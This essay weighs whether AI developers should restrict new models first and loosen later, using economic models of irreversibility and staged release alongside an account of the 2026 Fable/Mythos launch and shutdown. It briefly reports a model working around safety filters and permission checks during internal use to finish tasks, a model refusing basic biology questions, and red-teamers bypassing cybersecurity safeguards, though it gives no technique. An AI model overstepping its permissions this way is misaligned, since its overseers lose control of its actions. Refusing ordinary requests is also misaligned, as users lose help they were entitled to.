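# Whether AI developers should restrict new models first and loosen later

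## What is being decided when an AI model is released?

On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is open only to organisations that apply through a verification program.

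Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the company that built it use it. The company rarely knows at that point how much harm the model could do. Broadly, it can restrict the model now and relax the restrictions as evidence comes in, or it can release the model widely and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The main argument for restricting first, the asymmetry argument, is that loosening a restriction is easier than recalling a release. The usual reply, the competition objection, is that one company's caution achieves little when rivals will release comparable models anyway.

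### The steps of access

A model's first users normally work for the company that made it. *Staged release*, a forum post on how AI laboratories introduce their models, uses "release" only for access by outsiders and "deployment" more broadly, to include use within the laboratory. Internal use carries its own risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report on the previous version of the pair, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use, apparently to finish the task a user had set. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. At this stage the developer controls almost everything, including which employees can use the model and what it can access.

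The next stage is limited release, in which the developer chooses who outside the company can use the model. From April 2026 Anthropic gave an early model of the Mythos class to about 150 organisations, by the count in TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). These were defenders against cyberattacks and firms that maintain critical software. Early access gave them a defender-first window, which is time to find and repair weaknesses before the public can use a model that finds them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, uses a simple model of such a window in which the defender has the newest model and the attacker has the previous generation.

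Developers can also restrict where a model is available and which functions users can access. In June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to selected users in the United States (Dunya News, *OpenAI launches limited release of new model in US only*, 2026). *Staged release* suggests holding back fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, and powerful scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The post offers only weak support for staging when a new model is only slightly better than the last one, or when a laboratory already tests and monitors well. It considers staging more useful once small advances in capability could enable catastrophic misuse.

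General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, but the model still runs on servers the developer controls. This arrangement, called hosted access, lets the developer restrict use by topic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed misuse classifiers between the user and the model. These are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on another model's answers). If a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

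A developer can sell a capability without giving customers direct access to the model that has it. Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, but it built a code-scanning product on the model for every customer with an enterprise account. These customers receive a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model arbitrary questions.

(Some limits have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it expected more demand than its computers could serve. Lifting a limit of that kind says nothing about whether precautions get relaxed.)

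A developer that releases a model with open weights gives up nearly all control over it. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and once they are published anyone can copy, run and alter the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that safeguards hold up poorly after such a release because a user can retrain the model on new data, at little cost, until it stops refusing requests. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. The developer can still choose what to publish and when. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, and looked for problems between releases. "Staged release" originally meant this approach, but for hosted models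 the term now covers almost any gradual widening of access.

### Who decides

Developers mostly decide how their models are released, though the US government took a growing part in 2026. An executive order in June asked certain companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. It gave the government no mechanism for stopping a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Even so, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI opposed any permanent requirement of this kind and planned a wider rollout within weeks, according to Free Press Journal's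 *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*.

The government went further with Anthropic by issuing an order three days after Fable 5 went public. The order, issued on national security grounds, barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both models. According to the company's account in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*, officials apparently believed that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

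Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself asked for a formal power of this sort. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his proposal that the release of models failing high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". Even a law like that would reach only part of the system. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the chain from the model through the computing hardware to the finished application crosses borders, and that no single organisation controls all of it. Once a model's weights are public, there is also no company in which a supervisor could be stationed.

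### Two meanings of "roll back"

People on both sides of the argument say that a decision can always be rolled back, but they can mean opposite things. One is loosening, where the developer relaxes a restriction it imposed as a precaution and users can do more than before. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The other is a recall, such as the suspension in June, which took away something that customers already had and had perhaps begun to build on.

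A developer that says "we can roll it back" may be promising to lift a restriction later or to withdraw a release if necessary. It may fail to lift the restriction because nobody inside the company gains by doing so, or because the evidence never looks good enough. It may fail to withdraw the release because copies of the model, or the things people made with it, are already out of reach.

### False alarms and misses

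A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe can make two kinds of error. It can restrict a safe model, which is a false alarm, or release an unsafe one, which is a miss. "Safe" here means safe at a particular level of access, since a model may be safe when 150 vetted organisations can use it but unsafe when everyone can.

Suppose the developer puts the probability that general release would do serious harm at *p*. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the choice were made once and for all, restricting would have the lower expected cost whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

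*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or a little under 5%. A developer can therefore think a model is very probably safe and still be right to hold it back. But the threshold depends heavily on this ratio, and nobody has a good way to measure *M* for a kind of accident that has not happened yet.

*F* is not negligible either. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with the unrestricted model. It also said that Fable would pass most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. Medical researchers outside the trusted group therefore went without the new model's help on most of those requests, whether or not the danger was real.

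Misuse classifiers make the same two errors on individual requests. Anthropic tuned Fable's classifiers to catch too much, said so, and promised to narrow them later. The promise matters because a false alarm that ends after two months does far less harm than one that never ends. The formula above omits this duration, although the asymmetry argument depends on it.

### The asymmetry argument

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

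1. Before a wide release, the developer does not know whether the model will cause serious harm.
2. Waiting, or releasing to a few users first, yields information about that harm.
3. If the model turns out to be safe, the developer can loosen the restrictions.
4. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot fully recall it.
5. The cost of waiting is bearable.

Therefore the developer should restrict first and loosen later.

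The argument is named for the difference between premises 3 and 4. A developer can correct a false alarm but can't correct a miss, at least not completely, so it should prefer to risk the false alarm. Economists would say that restricting has option value, because the developer can still choose either course as evidence arrives. The conclusion also depends on the other premises, which are easy to overlook. For example, if the developer learned nothing by waiting three months, it would face the same choice as before and would have lost that time.

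Premise 1 is the least disputed. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. In the same report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in its cybersecurity tests came to light.

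How much a developer learns by waiting depends on what it does with the time. Anthropic used the limited release between April and June 2026 to build the classifiers that made a general release possible, so the wait produced safeguards as well as knowledge. But vetted defenders are a poor sample of the people who will later try to misuse a model. Although their use can show what the model is capable of, it probably shows much less about how criminals would get around its safeguards, and some of that evidence may come only after release.

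Premise 4 is clearly true of open weights. It needs qualifying for hosted access, because the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did within days of launching Fable 5. But switching it off does not undo an attack already carried out with its help, or erase a rival model trained on its answers.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The argument is related to the precautionary principle, which environmental lawmakers developed from the 1970s onward and which has two forms. The weak form holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is incomplete. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. A 1998 conference of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, called for the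 proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear that burden.

Under the weak form of the principle, a developer may restrict a new model without first proving that it is dangerous, and may still consider the restriction's drawbacks. Under the strong form, the model stays restricted until someone shows that it is safe, and in the strictest versions the drawbacks of waiting do not count at all. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected that the principle forbids weighing harms against benefits.

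Taken literally, the strong form would probably have permanently kept Fable 5 from the public. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic conceded that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. The asymmetry argument needs only the weak form, since premise 5 already includes the downside of waiting.

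### The competition objection

Suppose all five premises are true. The developer restricts its model, and four months later another company releases an equally capable model with fewer safeguards. People who wanted to misuse the capability now have it. According to the competition objection, the first developer's caution has achieved very little.

The facts behind the objection are plausible. In an essay that Lotz (2026) reports on in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei describes the leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous for open weights. The leading companies also don't always hold back together. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026)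 reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the decision bound only Anthropic.

The main target is an assumption that the five premises leave unstated: that a developer keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it by restricting its own model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, finds that holding a model back has safety value only if it delays somebody's access and the delay prevents some harm. Restriction doesn't keep the capability from an attacker who already has an adequate substitute, meaning another model that does the same job for them.

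Competition also casts doubt on premise 5. A developer with no rivals loses some months of revenue by waiting, but one with rivals may lose customers permanently, and with them some of its influence over how the rest of the industry behaves.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) separates misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, from loss of control over a model, which depends on how carefully its developer trained it and on whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Someone planning a cyberattack can use a rival's model instead. But if a model has a fault that makes it deceive its users or damage their systems, keeping it in the laboratory prevents that harm, whatever other companies release.

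## When does irreversibility make waiting the better choice?

Economists developed the asymmetry argument in the 1970s for decisions about land. An owner who leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but can't restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when an activity has uncertain environmental costs, efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

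### The irreversibility effect

When an investment can't be undone, delaying it can be the best choice even if delay has drawbacks. This holds only if future benefits are uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the 1974 papers established this for investments that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise in proportion to their size.

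The irreversibility effect holds if a decision-maker who expects better information keeps at least as much flexibility as they would if they expected to learn nothing more. This is weaker than a rule that people should always wait before doing something irreversible, and the difference matters for AI releases.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves in a few lines that expecting better information favors waiting when the choice is all-or-nothing. Committing now is worth the same however much information arrives later, because the decision-maker can no longer act on it. Staying uncommitted is worth at least as much with good information as with poor information. So anyone who would hold back when expecting poor information will also hold back when expecting good information, and some people who would have committed will now wait. This is true even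 for someone who is not risk-averse and cares only about the average outcome.

Environmental economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

### A two-period example

Suppose a developer is planning for two equal periods, perhaps three months each. Releasing its new model yields +10 per period if the model is safe and −30 per period if it is dangerous. These values are in arbitrary units and include gains and losses to everyone, not only the developer. The probability that the model is dangerous is 0.2, and a gain in the second period counts as much as one in the first.

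In a single period, release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the decision is final, and a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 30, the threshold formula gives 10/40, or 25%. The developer puts the chance of danger at 20%, so by that formula it should release.

If the release is irreversible, it is worth 2 + 2 = 4 over the two periods. If the developer instead waits one period, learns whether the model is safe, and releases it only if it is, the developer gets nothing in the first period and 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average in the second. Waiting is worth twice as much as releasing immediately, even though the model is probably safe and immediate release has a positive expected value.

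Waiting gives up 2, the average gain from the first period. It avoids an expected harm of 6 in the second, from a 20% chance of a harm of 30. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. By this rule the developer should wait, because the information is worth 6 and waiting gives up only 2.

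That calculation makes recall useless and waiting perfectly informative. Neither assumption is safe.

Take recall first. Suppose that releasing the model reveals whether it is dangerous by the end of the first period, and that a recall then removes a share *r* of the second-period harm. Release is now worth

2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − *r*) = 4 + 6*r*.

This exceeds 8 when *r* is greater than 2/3. A developer that could reliably prevent more than two-thirds of the later harm by switching the model off should therefore release it at once. With a perfect recall, release is worth 10, and the developer that waits gives up 2 for nothing. (Even a perfect recall leaves the harm of the first period in place. How large *r* is in practice is a question of fact.)

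Waiting may also fail to settle the matter. If it reveals the truth only with probability *w*, the developer that learns nothing is back where it started, and in the second period it releases for an average gain of 2. Waiting is then worth

8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*.

Waiting beats irreversible release only when *w*, the chance that testing settles the question, is greater than 1/3. A developer whose three months of tests have a one-in-four chance of settling the question would do better to release the model without waiting, even if it could never recall the model.

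Combining the two expressions, waiting is better when 2 + 6*w* is greater than 4 + 6*r*, or

*w* − *r* > 1/3.

So the developer has to compare how much it would learn by waiting with how well it could recall the model. If both are high, the comparison does not favour waiting. For example, if testing has a 90% chance of revealing the danger and recall would prevent 70% of the later harm, the gap is only 0.2 and the developer should release. The asymmetry argument supports waiting only if waiting would be informative and recall would work poorly.

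The figure of 1/3 comes from the invented stakes and has no authority of its own. The answers change considerably with the chance of danger:

| Chance of danger | Release, recall impossible | Release, recall complete | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 30% | −4 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%, the developer should release immediately, even if it can never take the model back. It would lose 6 by waiting and avoid a loss of only 3. A loose statement of the asymmetry argument would wrongly recommend waiting here, because the model might be dangerous, the release is irreversible and testing would reveal the truth. At 30%, releasing in the first period brings an expected loss, so the developer should wait if it would learn the truth by waiting, however completely it could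 recall the model. But if waiting would teach it nothing and it could recall the model completely, it should release the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

With these stakes, irreversible release is better than waiting for full information only when the chance of danger is below 1/7, or about 14%. With no prospect of learning, the threshold was 25%. The irreversibility effect therefore changes the decision only for a developer whose estimate is between those two figures. If the harm were ten times as large, the thresholds would be about 1.6% and 3.2%. Most of the extra caution would then come from the size of the harm, with irreversibility roughly halving the threshold.

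A longer future strengthens the effect. If the same gains and harms continued for ten periods, and the developer could learn the truth by waiting one period, it should release at once only if it thought the probability of danger was below about 3%. The short commercial life of AI models weakens this point. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a two-month wait would have taken up a large part of the time that Fable 5 was the company's newest model. But the harm may last longer than the benefit. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can misuse them long after better models have made them commercially worthless, so for open weights the calculation should include more periods of harm than of gain.

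### Partial commitments

The example treats release as all-or-nothing, but limited and staged releases are partial commitments, for which the theory is less clear-cut. Epstein worked through several cases.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave over farmland for highways now or later, but cannot turn a highway back into farmland. The irreversibility effect holds here, since a planner who expects better information paves less at first. Epstein's analysis also shows that information matters only if it could change what the planner does next. If two possible reports would both lead the planner to build no more roads, being able to tell them apart has no value in advance. Likewise, if a developer would release a model whatever a safety test found, waiting for the results has no option value.

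The effect can reverse when a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn more about the return on savings before deciding how much to spend next. Because money spent now can't be saved later, the prospect of information can be a reason to save more. But someone who will be able to invest wisely later can also expect to be better off on average, and so can afford to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's aversion to risk. Under Epstein's assumptions, the prospect of better information raises saving if relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how strongly people dislike proportional gambles) is below one, lowers it if it is above one, and has no effect at exactly one.

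Epstein found the same ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. When the firm expects better information, it orders fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but may order more if workers can't.

A staged release has some of this ambiguity. A developer that expects to learn quickly about misuse has a reason to start small, so that few people are using the model if it discovers a problem. It also has a reason to start larger, because it will be able to adjust its safeguards as it learns. Epstein's results don't establish which reason is stronger for an AI model. They do show that expecting to know more later isn't enough to justify releasing less now, because the choice also depends on what the developer would do with the knowledge.

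Narain and colleagues think economists have made too much of these exceptions. They argue that several conditions which later authors took to be necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so it can occur without them. They call the two genuine exceptions they discuss "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more usable test, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. Most releases of open weights probably meet this test. A developer that has published only a small model can respond to bad news by withholding its larger ones, while a developer that has published everything can do very little.

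### When precaution also sinks costs

Restrictions can cause permanent losses too. So far we have assumed that a developer that holds back loses only the gains it misses while it waits. Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument, that a developer can loosen its restrictions if the model turns out to be safe, depends on that assumption.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs two kinds of irreversibility in controlling greenhouse gases. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to emit less while the damage is uncertain. But pollution-control equipment is hard to convert to other uses, so if the damage proves small, society will have wasted the money. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports that in Kolstad's analysis, if none of the policy's cost is sunk, faster learning leads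 to lower emissions at the start, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can either raise or lower early emissions.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay a restriction. Pindyck considers a permanent cut in emissions whose whole cost is sunk, while the damage done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. The best policy is to delay the cut until the damage is well above the level at which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify it. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, the damage must reach twice that level. Waiting for more information here means letting the pollution continue. The same mathematics can therefore support delaying either a model's release or a regulation, depending on which is harder to undo.

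In the two-period example, let *k* be the permanent loss from restricting the model for one period, which could include customers who leave for good or patients who needed a treatment in that period. Waiting and learning the truth is then worth 8 − *k*, and it beats irreversible release only if *k* is less than 4. There may also be a chance *s* that the developer never lifts the restriction, even after learning that the model is safe, in which case waiting is worth 8(1 − *s*). That beats irreversible release only if *s* is less than one half, and it beats a release whose recall would remove half of the later harm, worth 7 in total, only if *s* is less than one eighth. So if hosted access already makes recall fairly good, even a modest chance that the restriction is never lifted can make waiting the worse choice.

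A restriction with an end date avoids part of this problem. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A developer could similarly announce that a restriction will lapse after two months unless new evidence supports it. The expiry would lower *s*, but it would not bring back customers already lost.

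### When time does the teaching

The case for waiting depends more on premise 2, that waiting yields information, than on irreversibility. Several economists have built models of AI adoption since 2023, and much of their disagreement comes from how they think people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes. In their model, an economy can move from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster than the old, but it may also lead to a disaster, such as widespread cyberattacks or disinformation that damages democracy. A disaster would harm every sector that had adopted the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology had become. Some of those sectors would then be unable to return to the old technology. As years pass without a disaster,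 people become more confident that none is coming.

The best course is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and typically to speed up later. In one example from the 2023 working paper, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a coming disaster takes 20 years on average to show itself, and an adopting sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 or almost 60 years, depending on how fast the new technology grows.

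Those decades, long for an industry that replaces its models every few months, follow largely from the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to show itself. After 20 years with no sign of one, the people in the worked case still put the chance of disaster at about 8%. If the average delay were one year, the same equations would cut the time to full adoption from about 40 years to about seven for the slower-growing version of the technology. Nobody has measured this delay for AI, and it surely differs between harms. A burst of automated fraud would appear within weeks, while a slow loss of skills among students might take years to detect.

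Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude, in a result they call surprising, that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly if the potential damage is large. Its harms grow along with its abilities, and its greatest benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay hardly reduces them. This supports premise 5, that the losses from waiting are bearable, for a whole society adopting a technology over decades. The support is much weaker for a company whose product will be out of date within months.

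In this account, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. One remedy is to bar it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others decide for themselves. Anthropic's topic-based restrictions on Fable 5 resemble this remedy.

However, the analysis offers no independent support for premise 2, so it gives someone who doubts that developers learn much by waiting no reason to reconsider. It assumes that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The analysis defends this as a simplification because many misuses can become apparent before a technology is in full use, but it acknowledges that early adoption may speed up learning.

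### When only use teaches

Joshua Gans, an economist who studies innovation, replaced that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He distinguishes "lab learning", which happens without any adoption, from learning by doing, which requires it. In his version of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in a given period equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. If half of them have adopted a harmful technology, there is a 50% chance that the harm is discovered in that period.

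In the two-period example, a developer that learns only from use does not benefit from waiting. It gives up the first period and then faces the same decision in the second, for an average gain of 2. If it can recall the model completely, it should release to everyone at once, because full release brings the most benefit and the most information. Gans finds that a reversible release can be worthwhile even for a pessimist who thinks the technology will do more harm than good on average. In the example, a developer that could not learn would refuse to release if the chance of danger were above 25%. If it learned from use and could recall the model completely, it should accept a chance of up to 40%.

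An irreversible release calls for a compromise. Let *x* be the share of possible users who get the model in the first period, and suppose that the developer can add users later but can't remove any. The first period is worth 2*x*. With probability 0.2*x* the model is dangerous and its users discover this, and the developer is then stuck with the harm at scale *x*. Otherwise it extends the model to everyone. The total comes to

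2 + 8*x* − 6*x*².

Releasing to nobody is worth 2, releasing to everyone is worth 4, and the best choice, *x* = 2/3, is worth about 4.67. So Gans's framework supports staged release even though it undermines the case for simply waiting. Waiting beats full irreversible release if it has more than a 1/3 chance of revealing the truth, but it beats the best partial release only if that chance is more than 4/9.

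A pessimistic developer can use partial release to gain information. If it puts the danger at 27% and expects to learn nothing, it would refuse an irreversible release. If it can learn from use, releasing to about 45% of users is worth 0.84, compared with zero for never releasing. An optimistic developer, by contrast, releases less when it expects to learn than when it doesn't, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave.

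OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 resembles this kind of step. OpenAI could not take back the small versions, but it could have withheld the largest one. The resemblance is imperfect because the larger model could do things that the small ones could not, and a small model's clean record is only limited evidence of how a large one will be used.

The same problem affects the formula's central assumption, that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the number of users. Who the users are matters at least as much. If the dangerous users come last, the earlier stages of a release can go smoothly and teach the developer little about the final one.

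Gans's argument allows for some learning in the laboratory. Testing before release works for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Misuse is an extreme case, because attackers look for whatever the tests did not cover. Some dangerous abilities are easier to find before release. For example, a developer can test whether its model knows how to make a known pathogen without letting anyone try to make it. Premise 2 may well hold for one danger and fail for another in the same model, so a developer that restricts access to study both should expect to learn about them at different speeds.

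Preparing for harm can also reduce the need to learn about it. If banks and hospitals have already strengthened their defences, a dangerous model does less damage, so finding out early whether it is dangerous matters less. Gans's examples of harm (job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks) are mostly ones that governments can do something about afterwards. His framework accounts for a very rare and very large catastrophe only by making the damage figure enormous. Learning from use is then a poor choice, because the first information may be the disaster itself.

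### A limit on speed

In practice developers learn in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models them together. At each date, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns some things by reaching a larger scale and others as time passes, but some facts require both. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for a long time, so neither a long trial with a few users nor a quick launch to millions would reveal it.

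The firm is also keener on the technology than society is, because it keeps a large part of the gains or escapes part of the harm. A regulator can tax or limit the firm, but does not know everything the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each date that depends on the evidence so far. The firm can choose any scale below the limit without paying anything, but faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes above it.

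The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it were scaling the technology itself with only its own information. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing more than the regulator, and no policy can do better than this limit. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. That can only help, because a firm keener to scale than society is would slow down only for a reason that should worry society even more.

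In Gans's version of the example, the limit would let the developer reach two-thirds of its users in the first period. It would then rise to full release if no harm appeared, and stay where it was otherwise. The developer would therefore have a schedule that sets out what each finding would change. The second main theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only one among policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one. The regulator therefore doesn't need to promise to follow the schedule against its own judgment, which makes loosening more credible than it would be under a fixed ban.

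Even when waiting teaches developers nothing, it can give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, with a lower chance of this at larger scales. In the two-period example, suppose waiting teaches the developer nothing, but its engineers have a chance *m* of making a dangerous model safe in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 2 + 8*m*, and it beats irreversible release when *m* is greater than 1/4. This threshold is lower than the one-in-three chance that a test needed, because a successful test only keeps a dangerous model off the market, while a successful repair also makes the model useful. Anthropic's wait while it built Fable's classifiers was for this kind of repair, and premise 2 as usually stated understates the value of such waiting.

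The authors do not think their result supports holding AI back in general. Looking back from June 2026, they call the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because later systems had caused no significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. That record doesn't settle whether the risk was worth taking at the time, but it suggests that a pause in 2023 would have left people without much of the evidence now available.

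They also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Two of their assumptions restrict what a developer can take from the theorem. The first is that the firm is at least as keen on the technology as society is, since a speed limit can slow a firm but cannot speed it up. The theorem therefore does not help with a company that keeps a safe model restricted because it fears bad publicity. The second is that the regulator faces a single firm. If a rival can scale up the same technology outside the limit, restricting the first firm no longer keeps the technology within it, and the value of waiting must be recalculated with the rival included.

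## How completely can a released model be withdrawn?

In the two-period example, immediate release was better if *r*, the share of later harm that a recall prevents, was above two-thirds. Premise 4 is only that a developer cannot *fully* recall a dangerous model, which is true whether *r* is 0.9 or zero. The value of *r* depends mostly on how the developer released the model.

For hosted access, *r* has two parts. The developer has to notice the harm and act on it, which it does with some probability *d*. Its action then stops only the harm that depends on its own servers, a share *c* of the total. So

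*r* = *d* × *c*,

and two fairly good figures can multiply to a disappointing one. If a developer has an 80% chance of acting in time, and 80% of the later harm depends on its servers, *r* is 0.64, just under the two-thirds it needs.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had helped test Fable before the launch and had approved it.

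Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Senior officials learned of this and contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the administration asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company refused, as Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that officials first called to ask for Fable to be taken down within 90 minutes but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

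At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

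Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials told FOX Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, and Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". They also complained that the company was too casual for a firm that had warned so loudly about these dangers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he added that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

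Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow, meaning that it did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities in general. The company had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It did not think that finding such a bypass justified recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

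The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with an improved misuse classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that in the days after the relaunch, some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

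During the suspension, Anthropic also ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how one flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the recall was a two-and-a-half-week false alarm that took almost nothing away from attackers, who could use other models instead. But on June 12 officials could not be sure that a narrow bypass would stay narrow, and a recall three days after launch is usually less disruptive than a later one.

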